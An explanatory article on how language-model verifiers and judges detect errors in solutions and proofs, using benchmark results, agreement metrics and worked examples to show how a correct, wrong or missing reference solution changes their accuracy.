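# Error detection with a reference solution in language-model verifiers

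## Solving, checking unaided and checking against a reference

A verifier, or judge, is a language model that assesses a solution written by a person or another model. Developers use verifiers to score benchmarks, choose among several attempts at a problem and supply feedback in training. Verifiers often accept solutions that contain errors, but a model that misses an error can often find it when its prompt also includes a correct solution.

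The problem is to find the smallest value of (x + 1/y)(y + 4/x) for positive numbers x and y. The candidate solution, meaning the one being checked, is as follows: "The sum of two positive numbers is at least twice the square root of their product, so x + 1/y ≥ 2√(x/y) and y + 4/x ≥ 4√(y/x). When the two bounds are multiplied, the square roots cancel and the product is at least 8, so the smallest value is 8."

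Both inequalities are true, and multiplying them is valid because everything is positive. A correct solution instead expands the brackets to get xy + 5 + 4/(xy). If t = xy, then t + 4/t is at least 4, with equality at t = 2, so the smallest value is 9. Comparing the two solutions shows that 8 is wrong and makes the fault easy to trace, because the correct solution gives a point where its bound is reached and the candidate doesn't. The candidate's bound can't be reached, since the bound on x + 1/y is exact only when xy = 1 and the bound on y + 4/x only when xy = 4. Someone reading the candidate alone could work this out, but would first have to think to ask whether 8 is ever reached.

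### Inputs, outputs and references

Solving starts from the problem alone, while blind checking starts from the problem and a candidate solution. Reference-conditioned checking adds a reference solution, which is assumed to be correct but may not be. The two kinds of checking can differ by only one field in a prompt template. *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of university-level proofs, uses a single checking prompt with an optional slot for a reference. It leaves the slot empty when testing models as verifiers and fills it in its automatic grader for new proofs.

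The verifier's required output also varies. A verdict is either "correct" or "incorrect", and a grade is a point on a scale. Error localisation means identifying the candidate's first wrong step. An explanation gives the reason that step is wrong, and a counterexample is a specific case in which a claim fails, such as an input on which a program returns the wrong result. In the algebra problem, a verifier that objected to multiplying the inequalities would reach the right verdict for a bad reason, and a test that scored only verdicts would give it full credit.

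Comparing these outputs takes a score that indiscriminate acceptance cannot inflate. Suppose that 80 of 100 solutions are valid and 20 are flawed, and that a verifier accepts 76 of the valid ones and rejects 8 of the flawed ones. Its accuracy is 84%, which sounds respectable, although it has let through 12 of the 20 flawed solutions. The true positive rate is the share of valid solutions that it accepts, here 76/80 or 95%. The true negative rate is the share of flawed solutions that it rejects, here 8/20 or 40%, and the false-positive rate is the other 60%. Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of the true positive rate (TPR) and the true negative rate (TNR):

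balanced F1 = 2 × TPR × TNR / (TPR + TNR) = 2 × 0.95 × 0.40 / 1.35 ≈ 0.56

Benchmarks usually multiply balanced F1 by 100. On the same solutions, a verifier that accepted everything would have 80% accuracy but a balanced F1 of 0, while one that decided by coin toss would have a balanced F1 of about 50.

Verifiers can be much better at judging whether a whole solution is correct than at finding its first wrong step. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians mark all 1,860 steps in 200 model-written solutions to recent competition problems, then scored each verifier on several tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 reached a balanced F1 of 89.5 for the verdict on a whole solution, 85.8 for the correctness of each step and 69.7 for the first wrong step. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 85.5 on the verdict to 52.5 on the first wrong step. Prompting accounts for some of GPT-5's drop.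 Taking the first wrong step from its step-by-step labels, instead of asking for it directly, raised that score to 75.7, still well below its score on the verdict.

A verifier can also explain an error well and still grade the solution too generously. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem that asked for a function whose p-th power has a finite integral but whose q-th power does not for any other exponent q. One model's construction failed for every q below p. GPT-5.2 Pro spotted this error and called it fundamental, but gave half marks. Gonzalez and colleagues treat that as leniency, a verifier's tendency to accept flawed solutions or grade them too high.

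References vary as much as outputs do. For the algebra problem, the weakest useful reference is the final answer, 9, which settles the verdict, but the verifier must still find the error. A worked solution adds the expansion and the point where equality holds. A marking scheme lists the steps that earn points and the errors that lose them for a specific problem. For this problem, it might withhold half the marks from any solution that does not show that its bound is reached. The strongest reference is a note that names the known error, in this case that xy cannot equal both 1 and 4.

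A final answer doesn't help a verifier catch a faulty argument for a true statement. Kong and colleagues reproduce a model's attempted proof that, among smooth closed curves enclosing a fixed area, the circle has the shortest perimeter. The statement is true, but the proof establishes only that a shortest curve must be a circle if one exists, not that one exists. The expert reviewer marked the concluding step as a fatal error. A worked solution that included an existence argument would help a verifier notice that the candidate proof lacks one.

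### Is checking easier than solving?

Many people expect checking to be easier than solving, and for some problems it is. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of Sudoku, where the solver has to try many candidates against the constraints, while the checker only has to confirm that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes in a full grid contains the digits 1 to 9. *RLVE* (2025), a work on training environments for language models, takes advantage of this difference by using a short program to check the model's grid against the rules, so nobody has to write a solver.

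The Clay Mathematics Institute's *P vs NP* gives an example in which four hundred students apply for a hundred dormitory places, and the Dean supplies a list of pairs who must not both get in. Checking a proposed group of a hundred means comparing its 4,950 pairs with the list. Finding an acceptable group from scratch seems hopeless because there are so many possible choices. Computer scientists call this an NP problem, meaning that a proposed answer is quick to check, whether or not an answer is quick to find.

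*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) applies the idea to reasoning. Solving means finding a chain of deductions from the premises to the conclusion, while checking means confirming that a given chain is valid. Described this way, checking looks much easier because the chain has already been found.

This picture assumes that each link is easy to test. That is true of Sudoku and of proofs in a formal language such as Lean, where a program checks every inference. A proof in ordinary prose has no such test. It uses phrases like "it follows that", cites theorems without their conditions, and omits cases that the writer thought too obvious to include. To decide whether such a link holds, the checker may have to supply the missing derivation, which is part of the work of solving. The checker also cannot save effort by skipping the parts that look routine, because it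 should accept a proof only if every link holds.

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) builds this requirement into a procedure. Every step starts with a conservative default status. The checking agent marks a step as verified only after deriving an elaboration of it, and as flawed only after identifying a distinct logical error. In a test on 21 research-grade proofs, the agent failed to verify three of the valid ones. The sample is small, but the failures illustrate a drawback of the method, since failing to derive a step does not show that the step is false.

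Redoing the work can also lead a verifier to accept a flawed proof. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, had six models check olympiad proofs without a reference or a problem-specific marking scheme. Balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, ranged from 76.6% to 87.7%. They then read flawed proofs that the models had accepted. In one case, the open model GPT-OSS-120B reproduced an invalid combination of inequalities and approved it. In another, it invented a justification that the proof lacked and passed the proof as if it had included one. Naik and colleagues found both behaviours in every model they examined. The second suggests that mathematical skill alone may not make a good checker, because silently filling a gap takes some skill.

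Pandit and colleagues, by contrast, found direct evidence that models check solutions better than they produce them. They had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 check their own solutions. On nearly every problem, the share of steps that a model judged correctly was higher than the share it had got right when solving. But a model can achieve this with little ability to find errors. A verifier that labels every step "correct" agrees with the human annotators on exactly the steps that are correct, so its two shares are equal. If it also catches one error without raising a false alarm, its share for checking is higher. Claude Sonnet 4 labeled the overwhelming majority of steps "correct".

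Whether checking is easier than solving probably depends on the problem. Whether a reference makes checking easier is a separate question, which compares checking the same candidate with and without the reference. A reference can help even where unaided checking is no easier than solving. For example, a verifier that cannot fill the gaps in a long proof may find the missing steps in the reference. An ideal checker would never do worse with a reference, since it could ignore it, but a language model may reject a valid candidate for taking a different route or trust a reference that is wrong.

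### How well models check blind in 2026

The verification part of AdvancedMathBench contains 888 model-written proofs of problems ranging from undergraduate courses to doctoral qualifying exams. For each flawed proof, experts recorded the first fatal error, which breaks the argument, and any earlier recoverable errors, such as a slip in notation. The verifiers saw only the problem and the proof. Kong and colleagues scored them twice, first on the verdict alone and then also on the reason and location of the error.

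| Verifier | TPR, verdict | TNR, verdict | Balanced F1, verdict | TNR, with reason and location | Balanced F1, with reason and location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 74.1 | 55.8 | 65.1 |
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9 | 73.3 | 76.0 | 55.1 | 64.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.0 | 49.0 | 64.4 | 39.1 | 55.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 54.4 | 35.0 | 51.0 |
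| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2 | 38.7 | 55.0 | 32.0 | 47.9 |

When scoring includes the reasons for and locations of errors, the best score is DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 65.1. Models are nearly always worse at rejecting flawed proofs than at accepting valid ones. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs but also about 62% of the flawed ones. Across all eleven models, the true negative rate fell by 12.3 points on average when the reason also had to be right, so a fair number of correct rejections were based on incomplete or mistaken reasons.

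Some features of the test push these numbers down. Kong and colleagues kept proofs on which a screening model's repeated verdicts disagreed, which makes the set harder than a random sample. Their scoring rules also count a proof as incorrect if its only error is recoverable. The models tested are those available by July 2026, and later ones may well do better. Still, most of the misses involved more than trivial slips. Of the 112 flawed proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted, 74 had errors of reasoning and 25 had structural faults such as an incomplete argument.

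GPT-5.5 seldom makes those errors itself. It was the best prover in the benchmark, scoring 64.5 on the undergraduate problems and 48.9 on the qualifying-exam problems, and only 28 of its 94 failed proofs failed because of reasoning or structural errors. Avoiding a mistake while writing and noticing it in someone else's text seem to be partly separate abilities, although the stronger provers tended to reject more of the invalid proofs. GPT-5.5 also rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it treated things like conventional omissions as real errors.

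QEDBench gives false-positive rates for another set of judges, whose task was easier than blind checking because each had a marking scheme for the problem along with the candidate proof, though no reference solution. The benchmark has 272 problems and more than 1,300 model-written proofs, and a score of at least 0.9 out of 1 counts as a pass. Gonzalez and colleagues report that, under the marking scheme the human experts used, Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8% of the proofs that the experts had failed, DeepSeek-V3 39.6% and GPT-5.2 Pro 38.0%.

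A stricter grading scheme, which penalised the use of advanced theorems without derivation, changed this only a little. The rate fell to 34.4% for GPT-5.2 Pro and 35.1% for DeepSeek-V3. It was 39.4% for Grok 4, 41.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, 41.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, 59.5% for Qwen 2.5 Max and 72.1% for Llama 4 Maverick. The human grades came from the more permissive scheme, so the comparison is not exact. The judges also had to give a score before writing any explanation, which might have made them less accurate. But in runs with a written critique, Gonzalez and colleagues found that the judges frequently identified substantial flaws and still passed the proof.

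In AdvancedMathBench, Kong and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, the model in the bottom row of the table, to score the verifiers' reports. Its prompt included the experts' notes on what was wrong with each proof, and its assessments agreed with those of human experts 96.7% of the time. When it checked the proofs itself without the notes, the same model rejected 38.7% of the flawed ones. Comparing a report with a note is a different task from checking a proof, so the difference between the two figures does not measure the value of a reference. However, the high agreement rate makes it unlikely that gpt-oss-120b missed all those errors because it could not understand a description of them.

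## What a correct answer gives a judge that could not find it

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had judges grade the same candidate solutions with and without a reference, and recorded whether each judge could answer the question itself. If a judge can check only what it can solve, a reference should help it most on the questions it gets wrong. Badshah and Sajjad (2024) had already noticed in *Reference-Guided Verdict* that models that had answered a question wrongly still judged answers to it accurately once they had the reference.

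### The experiment

Krumdick and colleagues used 200 questions. Of these, 160 form BFF-Bench, a business and finance set they built with financial analysts, who wrote a worked solution to each question. Each question and solution took about an hour to write, clean up and verify. The other 40 were the maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older benchmark, with corrected references.

Six models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Phi-4, Qwen 2.5 7B, Yi 1.5 34B and Gemma 2 2B) answered every question, which produced 1,200 candidate solutions. Three annotators, who could see the reference, marked each solution "correct", "incorrect" or "not sure". They marked a solution incorrect if its steps conflicted with the reference, even if it reached the right answer. Krumdick and colleagues dropped the 14% of solutions on which the annotators reached no clear consensus.

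All the models except Gemma, which too often failed to give a verdict in the required format, then acted as judges. Each judge graded the same solutions with no reference, with its own answer as the reference, and with the human-written reference. Its grade was the majority verdict from five runs. In a second task, pairwise grading, the judge received one correct and one incorrect solution to the same question and had to pick the correct one. It judged every pair in both orders, and a choice that changed with the order counted as a tie.

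### Cohen's kappa

Krumdick and colleagues report how well the judges agreed with the annotators as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. The table shows the verdicts from the earlier example of 100 solutions:

| | Experts: correct | Experts: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 76 | 12 | 88 |
| Judge: incorrect | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The judge and the experts agree on 84 of the 100 solutions, so the observed agreement, p_o, is 0.84. The chance agreement, p_e, is how often they would agree if the judge gave out the same number of each verdict without reading anything. Both would say "correct" 0.88 × 0.80 = 70.4% of the time and "incorrect" 0.12 × 0.20 = 2.4% of the time, so p_e is 0.728. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the judge actually fills:

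kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.84 − 0.728) / (1 − 0.728) ≈ 0.41

A judge that accepted everything would have a kappa of 0.

*Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of questions about statutes, gives real results to compare with the invented example. Its judge and the human raters both accepted 61.2% of GPT-4o's answers and both rejected 27.1%. The judge rejected another 10.8% that the raters accepted, and accepted 0.9% that they rejected. Raw agreement is 88.3%, only about four points higher than in the invented example, but kappa works out to 0.74 because correct and incorrect answers were more evenly balanced, which lowers chance agreement to 55%, and the judge caught nearly all the wrong ones.

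Kappa depends on how common each verdict is, so it is safest for comparing conditions that use the same solutions. Comparisons between easy and hard questions need more care.

### Agreement with and without a reference

The April 2026 revision of *No Free Labels* gives these kappas for grading single solutions. "Failed" and "right" refer to whether the judge had itself answered the question correctly.

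| Judge | Failed, no reference | Failed, own answer | Failed, human reference | Right, no reference | Right, own answer | Right, human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Phi-4 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
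| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 |

Without a reference, the judges did little better than chance on questions they had answered incorrectly. The human reference raised GPT-4o's kappa by 0.65 on the questions it had answered incorrectly and by 0.13 on those it had answered correctly. The other four judges also gained more on the questions they had answered incorrectly.

GPT-4o's kappa was higher on failed questions (0.81) than on the others (0.59), but this probably has more to do with how kappa is calculated than with the judge. By F1, which Krumdick and colleagues also report, GPT-4o with a human reference did about equally well on both groups, at 0.84 and 0.86. The 0.81 is also imprecise, with a confidence interval of ±0.13. When they reworded the prompt, the three figures for failed questions became 0.10, 0.10 and 0.67, so the direction of the gain is clear but we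 can't be sure of its size.

The pairwise results are similar. On questions GPT-4o had failed, its kappa was 0.30 with no reference, 0.16 with its own answer and 0.83 with the human reference. On questions it had answered correctly, the figures were 0.78, 0.86 and 0.92. These are higher partly because the task is easier. Every pair contains exactly one correct solution, and the two solutions often differ a lot in quality.

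A good reference can also make up for a weaker judge. Over all the questions, Qwen 2.5 7B with human references had a kappa of 0.63, while GPT-4o had 0.52 with its own answers and 0.47 with no reference. With the reworded prompt, Qwen again had 0.63 and GPT-4o had 0.53 with its own answers. (An overall kappa can be higher than the kappas for both groups of questions, as Qwen's is, because pooling also rewards a judge for accepting more solutions to easy questions than to hard ones.)

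The questions a judge answers incorrectly are presumably harder than the rest, and their solutions may contain subtler errors. That could explain why the judge grades those solutions less accurately without a reference, even if its own failure to answer plays no part. But it can't explain the gain from the reference, because the judge graded the same solutions with and without it. Seeing a correct answer removed most of the difficulty of grading them, whatever the cause of that difficulty.

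### Comparing instead of solving

One BFF-Bench question concerns Abigail, who leases telephones for her sales staff for two years from April 1, 2023. She pays $3,000 at the start of the lease and $9,000 at the end of each year. The question asks how the lease affects her accounts for 2023 under IFRS 16, an international accounting standard. The reference divides the total of $21,000 evenly over the two years, or $10,500 a year, and charges nine months of that, $7,875, to 2023. Because Abigail has paid only $3,000 by the end of 2023, she records an accrued expense of $4,875.

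Suppose a candidate solution gives the 2023 expense as $3,000. Without the reference, rejecting it requires knowing that the standard allows a simplified treatment for low-value items, that telephones qualify, and that this treatment spreads the cost over time regardless of when payments are made. The judge then has to do the calculation. With the reference, the judge only has to compare $3,000 with the reference answer of $7,875. The reference also includes a statement that the expense differs from the payment, and the candidate's mistake is treating them as the same.

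Comparing an answer with a reference still takes some skill, because the judge has to tell a rounding difference from a real one and recognise the same treatment when it is worded differently. With human references, overall kappas ranged from 0.63 for Qwen and Yi to 0.78 for Llama, so the choice of judge still mattered.

A reference might help a judge even if it adds no knowledge, for instance by making the judge read more carefully. Giving judges their own answers as references tests this. In pairwise grading, doing so raised kappa for all five judges on the questions they had answered correctly and for none of them on the questions they had failed. Results were less consistent in single grading, where Llama and Qwen gained a little on failed questions, but never as much as they gained from a human reference. So most of the benefit comes from the reference being right. A judge that compares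 a solution with its own wrong answer may just prefer solutions that contain the same mistake.

Krumdick and colleagues also tried three other kinds of reference on the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. The first was GPT-4o's own answer, which human annotators had confirmed was correct. The second was a random reference, taken from a different question. The third was a wrong reference, which people made by editing the correct one to reach a different answer in the same style. The kappas below cover all the judges, except in the last column, which omits GPT-4o because it had failed none of these questions.

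| Reference | Judge had answered correctly | Judge had failed |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o's, confirmed correct | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| None | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| Wrong | 0.22 | 0.24 |

The confirmed GPT-4o answers did nearly as well as the human ones, so human authorship matters little. This is also evidence that the human references don't raise agreement with the annotators mainly by giving judges the same wording and choice of steps that the annotators saw while grading. If they did, correct answers in another model's words should have helped much less, but among judges that had failed the question, those answers produced most of the gain.

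Krumdick and colleagues tested whether a program could get the same benefit in pairwise grading by choosing whichever solution was more similar to the reference. Three measures of shared wording (METEOR, ROUGE and BLEU) had kappas of 0.28, 0.26 and 0.15. Embedding models, which represent texts with similar meanings as nearby vectors, ranged from 0.18 to 0.35. Reward models, which learn from human preferences to score solutions without a reference, reached 0.44 at best. Every language-model judge with a human reference did better than all of these. This makes sense for a question like Abigail's, where a wrong solution can share nearly all its words with the reference and differ in one number.

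The references contained both the final answer and the reasoning, and Krumdick and colleagues had no condition with the answer alone, so their results don't separate what the two contribute. The kappas also don't show whether a judge found the faulty step. The annotators had to consider the steps, but the analysis compares only one verdict per solution, and finding the first wrong step requires comparing individual steps.

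### Wrong references and irrelevant ones

On the questions that the judges had answered correctly, a random reference lowered kappa from 0.56 to 0.47, while a wrong one lowered it to 0.22. The wrong reference does more harm because it looks like an answer to the question but disagrees with a correct solution, and the judge has been told in its prompt that the reference is always correct. A judge can easily recognise that a random reference is irrelevant and fall back on its own assessment.

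The errors fit this explanation. With wrong references, the judges rejected many correct solutions but accepted few incorrect ones, while random references did not have this effect. A judge that followed a wrong reference perfectly would reject every solution except those that made the same mistake, and its kappa would be close to 0. The judges scored higher partly by accident, because when they accepted a solution, they had usually concluded wrongly that it agreed with the reference.

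The extra harm from a wrong reference appears only on questions the judge could have answered. On questions it had failed, kappa was 0.24 with a wrong reference and 0.22 with none, probably because the judge was already near chance and kappa had little room to fall.

Wrong references also turn up outside experiments. GPT-4 wrote the references for MT-Bench's maths and reasoning questions, and Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 were incorrect or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning. One question asks for the area of the triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The reference uses the right formula, which should give half the absolute value of 0 − 3 − 3, or 3. But a dropped minus sign changes the sum to 0 + 3 − 3, so the reference gives the area as 0 and wrongly describes the points as lying on a straight line. A judge that followed this reference would reject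 every solution that got the area right.

Krumdick and colleagues therefore advise anyone who uses model-written references to have a person check them. Even then, judges may favor their own answers. The judges accepted more incorrect solutions when grading their own work than when grading other models'. This gap was especially large when they had no reference or used their own answer as the reference, and human references narrowed it.

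### Newer judges and other subjects

GPT-4o and the other judges in *No Free Labels* date from 2024, but work from 2026 supports the same conclusion. In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, Kranti and Vajjala (2026) tested judges in three languages and found that they tended to give wrong answers too much credit when they had no reference. Adding a reference reversed up to 85% of the verdicts in some settings. A reversal is not necessarily an improvement, but the changes generally agreed with human judgments on the subset that people had annotated.

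*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) suggests that judges are generous because most responses look good on their own, and a judge with nothing to compare them with has little reason to mark them down. In a test on 5,000 prompts, 12 judge models rated single responses without a reference, and their scores bunched near the top of the scale.

*Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (November 2026) tested judges on questions for which fluency is a particularly poor guide to correctness. Six systems produced 4,530 answers to 755 numerical questions about perovskite solar cells, and only 20.4% of the answers were correct. Removing the answer key affected the judges' accuracy far more than switching judges did. Without the key, two open models with 8 and 14 billion parameters could not reliably tell correct answers from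 incorrect ones. Eight passages retrieved from the scientific literature did not make up for the missing key, because many of the questions asked for something like a median or an extreme value across a large number of papers, and the key already contained that value.

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, likewise found that the information a judge is given matters more than the choice of judge. They compared three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17. On a benchmark of claims that should follow from a source text, the best judge without the source had a balanced accuracy of 0.587, while the worst judge with the source had 0.775.

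In their results, a reference helped on questions with a single answer but did not help by itself on news summaries, where balanced accuracy was 0.552 with the reference and 0.565 for blind checking. When the judge had the original article, adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of the article's gain in precision, which is the share of the judge's complaints that point to real errors. Any value for Abigail's 2023 expense other than the correct one is an error, but an article has many good summaries, so a difference from one of them is weak evidence of a mistake.

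### When the reference contradicts the judge

In one of Krumdick and colleagues' tests, the incorrect reference swapped the definitions of annuities and IRAs (American retirement accounts). GPT-4o noted that the reference was inaccurate and accepted the correct solution anyway. The researchers saw this several times, but only with GPT-4o.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, studied such conflicts with 13 judges and four sets of factual questions. They replaced each correct reference answer with a false one. A plausible swap might replace the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon with another goalkeeper, Jens Lehmann, while a random swap might replace him with Joyce John II, who never played football. The judge then graded two candidate answers, one with the original answer and one with the swapped answer. Its instructions were to grade against the reference, so the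 swapped answer counted as correct.

The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell when the false reference replaced the true one. SciQ contains science questions, and PopQA contains mostly "who" questions.

| Judge | SciQ, random swap | SciQ, plausible swap | PopQA, random swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59.8 | 13.2 | 13.5 |
| GPT-4o | 48.7 | 22.0 | 27.1 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 49.3 | 19.1 | 13.0 |
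| Qwen 3 30B, thinking version | 13.8 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 0.4 |

Most of the judges often failed to follow the reference. With random swaps on SciQ, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 49.8%. A judge that followed the reference would score 100% on this test, one that relied only on its own knowledge would score 0%, and one that rejected both candidates would score 50%. Lee and colleagues found that the judges' most common failure was rejecting an answer that matched the false reference. GPT-4o's score is consistent with accepting an answer only when the reference and its own knowledge both support it. Llama's accuracy fell to 36.2%, which is possible only if it also accepted some true answers that the reference contradicted.

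Several tests indicate that the judges' own beliefs cause this fall in accuracy. When Lee and colleagues chose a false reference that matched what the judge already believed, the fall almost disappeared, so the judges understood the task. The fall was also larger for well-known replacement names than for obscure ones, and smaller for facts that change quickly, which a model is likely to be less certain about.

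Changing the prompt only partly helped. A firmer instruction to follow the reference reduced GPT-4o's loss on SciQ's random swaps from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Asking it to reason step by step increased that loss to 66.2 points, although it reduced the loss for plausible swaps. Larger models were generally no better than smaller ones. However, the thinking version of Qwen 3 did much better than the ordinary version of the same size, and GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points on any of the four sets.

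These results seem to conflict with those of Krumdick and colleagues, in whose study wrong references led judges to reject correct solutions. The difference probably lies in the questions. Lee and colleagues asked about facts that the models could answer reliably, and often replaced the correct answer with an absurd one. The wrong references in *No Free Labels* were careful edits of long solutions to difficult problems, where a judge's own answer is less reliable. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) reviews a wider set of studies and reaches a similar view. Judges that see earlier scores drift towards them even when told to ignore them, and models that audit code miss more flaws when falsely told that the code is safe, yet judges often ignore a wrong reference answer. How far a model follows such a signal depends on the task and the form of the signal.

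Whether a judge should follow the reference depends on whether the reference is right. Lee and colleagues count every departure from it as an error, which suits a benchmark whose answers are deliberately out of date or fictional. Someone who wants to find real mistakes would prefer a judge that spots a bad reference, as GPT-4o did with the retirement accounts. GPT-5 scored 95.3% on SciQ's random swaps, so it rejected at least 90% of the true answers because a false reference contradicted them. A judge that follows the reference this closely makes full use of a correct one, but if the reference had an error like the one in MT-Bench's triangle problem, the judge would grade almost every correct solution wrongly unless its instructions allowed it to question the reference.

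## How comparison with a reference locates the first wrong step

A judge could reach a verdict on Abigail's lease by comparing two numbers, but to find the first wrong step, it has to compare the arguments that led to them. Two correct arguments for the same number can look very different.

The table shows a reference solution and two flawed candidates for the problem of counting the integers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 2 or 3.

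| Step | Reference (67) | Candidate answering 83 | Candidate answering 68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 numbers are divisible by 2 | 50 numbers are divisible by 2 | Numbers divisible by neither leave remainder 1 or 5 when divided by 6 |
| 2 | 33 are divisible by 3 | 33 are divisible by 3 | Remainder 1: 7, 13, …, 97, which is 16 numbers |
| 3 | Steps 1 and 2 both count the 16 multiples of 6 | 50 + 33 = 83 | Remainder 5: 5, 11, …, 95, which is 16 numbers |
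| 4 | 50 + 33 − 16 = 67 | | 16 + 16 = 32, and 100 − 32 = 68 |

The 83 candidate counts the multiples of 6 twice. The 68 candidate uses a valid method, but its list in step 2 omits 1, so it counts 32 numbers divisible by neither 2 nor 3 instead of 33.

To compare a solution with the reference, the verifier splits both into steps, aligns the steps, finds the first place where they diverge, decides whether the divergence is an error or another valid route, and explains any error. A language model may do all of this in one response and in no clear order, but each part can fail in a different way.

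For the 83 candidate, a line-by-line comparison is enough to locate the error. The candidate's first two steps agree with the reference, but it omits the reference's step 3, so its sum is too large by the 16 subtracted there. For the 68 candidate, the reference shows that the answer is wrong but has no line that matches the mistake. A verifier can infer from the reference's answer of 67 that 33 numbers are divisible by neither 2 nor 3, so the candidate's count of 32 is one too few. It still has to check both lists itself to find the missing number.

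### Splitting and aligning the steps

Two solutions to the same problem rarely have the same number of steps. In *SPARE*, Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych (2025) created training labels by having a language model compare each step of a candidate solution with a reference. A candidate step can match one reference step, several or none. In one of their examples, a candidate calculates in a single step that Jake has 10 + 6 − 4 = 12 candies. The reference first subtracts the 4 candies that Jake gave away, leaving 6, and then adds the 6 that he bought. A verifier that compared the candidate's step with only the first reference step would wrongly report an error, because 12 doesn't match 6.

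About 20% of the steps that Rizvi and colleagues labelled by hand needed this kind of multiple match, and Llama 3 8B, a small model, labelled them less accurately than the rest. Overall, its labels agreed with the human ones on 87.5% of steps in grade-school problems and 76.2% in competition problems. The model sometimes miscounted the steps. In one case it stopped after the third step of a five-step solution, so it could not have found an error in the last two.

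A separate program can also do the aligning. In *Stepwise Verification and Remediation of Student Reasoning Errors*, Daheim, Macina and colleagues (2024) adapted the Needleman–Wunsch algorithm, which biologists use to line up protein sequences. Their program embeds each step and measures how similar each candidate step is to each reference step. If two steps are similar enough, it pairs them. Otherwise it chooses the best-scoring of three options: pairing them anyway at a penalty, marking the reference step as missing from the candidate, or marking the candidate step as an addition. The pairs have to stay in order. For the 83 candidate, a good alignment would pair the first two steps with their counterparts, mark the reference's step 3 as missing and pair the two final sums.

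Daheim and colleagues tested the program on 30 pairs of solutions that people had aligned by hand. Its accuracy was 61.4% with the best embeddings, 51.9% when it matched steps by their numerical results and 43.6% with random similarity scores. The 68 candidate shows why matching by numbers is risky. Its faulty step 2 gives a count of 16, while the 16 in the reference's step 3 is the number of multiples of 6. Pairing these steps would seem to confirm the wrong count.

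Matching by meaning has the opposite problem, because it can accept a wrong step. "50 + 33 = 83" and "50 + 33 − 16 = 67" should be aligned because they serve the same purpose, and an embedding model would probably rate them as similar. But one of them is the wrong step, so the verifier can use alignment only to find which steps to compare.

### From a difference to an error

A missing step is not always an error. The 83 candidate would have been correct if it had gone straight from step 2 to 50 + 33 − 16 = 67. Its first wrong step is therefore the addition in step 3, which contains a false claim.

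Models also miss obvious differences between a step and the reference. In one problem that Rizvi and colleagues describe, the task is to find the 100th digit after the decimal point in 6/7. The reference gives the repeating block as 857142, so the sixth digit is 2, but the model accepted a step that gave it as 0. In another problem, the task is to count the ways four friends can divide into two cooks and two cleaners. The reference multiplies four choices for the first cook by three for the second, then halves the product because the order doesn't matter. The candidate began with four choices for who cooks and three for who cleans. The model matched the two fours and labeled the step a complete match.

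A verifier can also miss an error because the final answers agree. Suppose a candidate for the divisibility problem counts 34 multiples of 3 and 17 multiples of 6. Both counts are one too high, but the final answer is still correct because 50 + 34 − 17 = 67. Comparing the counts with step 2 of the reference exposes both errors. In a test on model-written solutions, *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026) found that the detection rate for flawed reasoning was 93.5% when the final answer was wrong and 83% when it was right. Its preliminary experiments suggest that reference reasoning in the style of a marking scheme helps when flawed reasoning reaches the right answer.

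*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) tries to deal with this problem in its prompts for checking physics solutions. One prompt supplies the correct answer but warns that a solution can reach it despite a false step. Another withholds the answer and all later steps, so the model has to judge each step by what comes before it.

Once the verifier has found the error, it still has to explain it. "The answer should be 67" is true of both flawed candidates but doesn't explain what went wrong in either. The verifier can take its explanation for the 83 candidate from the reference, which mentions the double counting, but it has to supply its own for the 68 candidate. Proofs are harder still, because a misapplied lemma may not produce a wrong number at all. In a study by Daheim and colleagues, teachers judged 82.4% of Llama 3 70B's descriptions of students' errors and 70.6% of GPT-3.5's to be correct.

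### Valid solutions that take another route

If the 68 candidate had included the number 1, it would have been correct despite having almost nothing in common with the reference. A verifier that treats every difference as an error would have rejected it.

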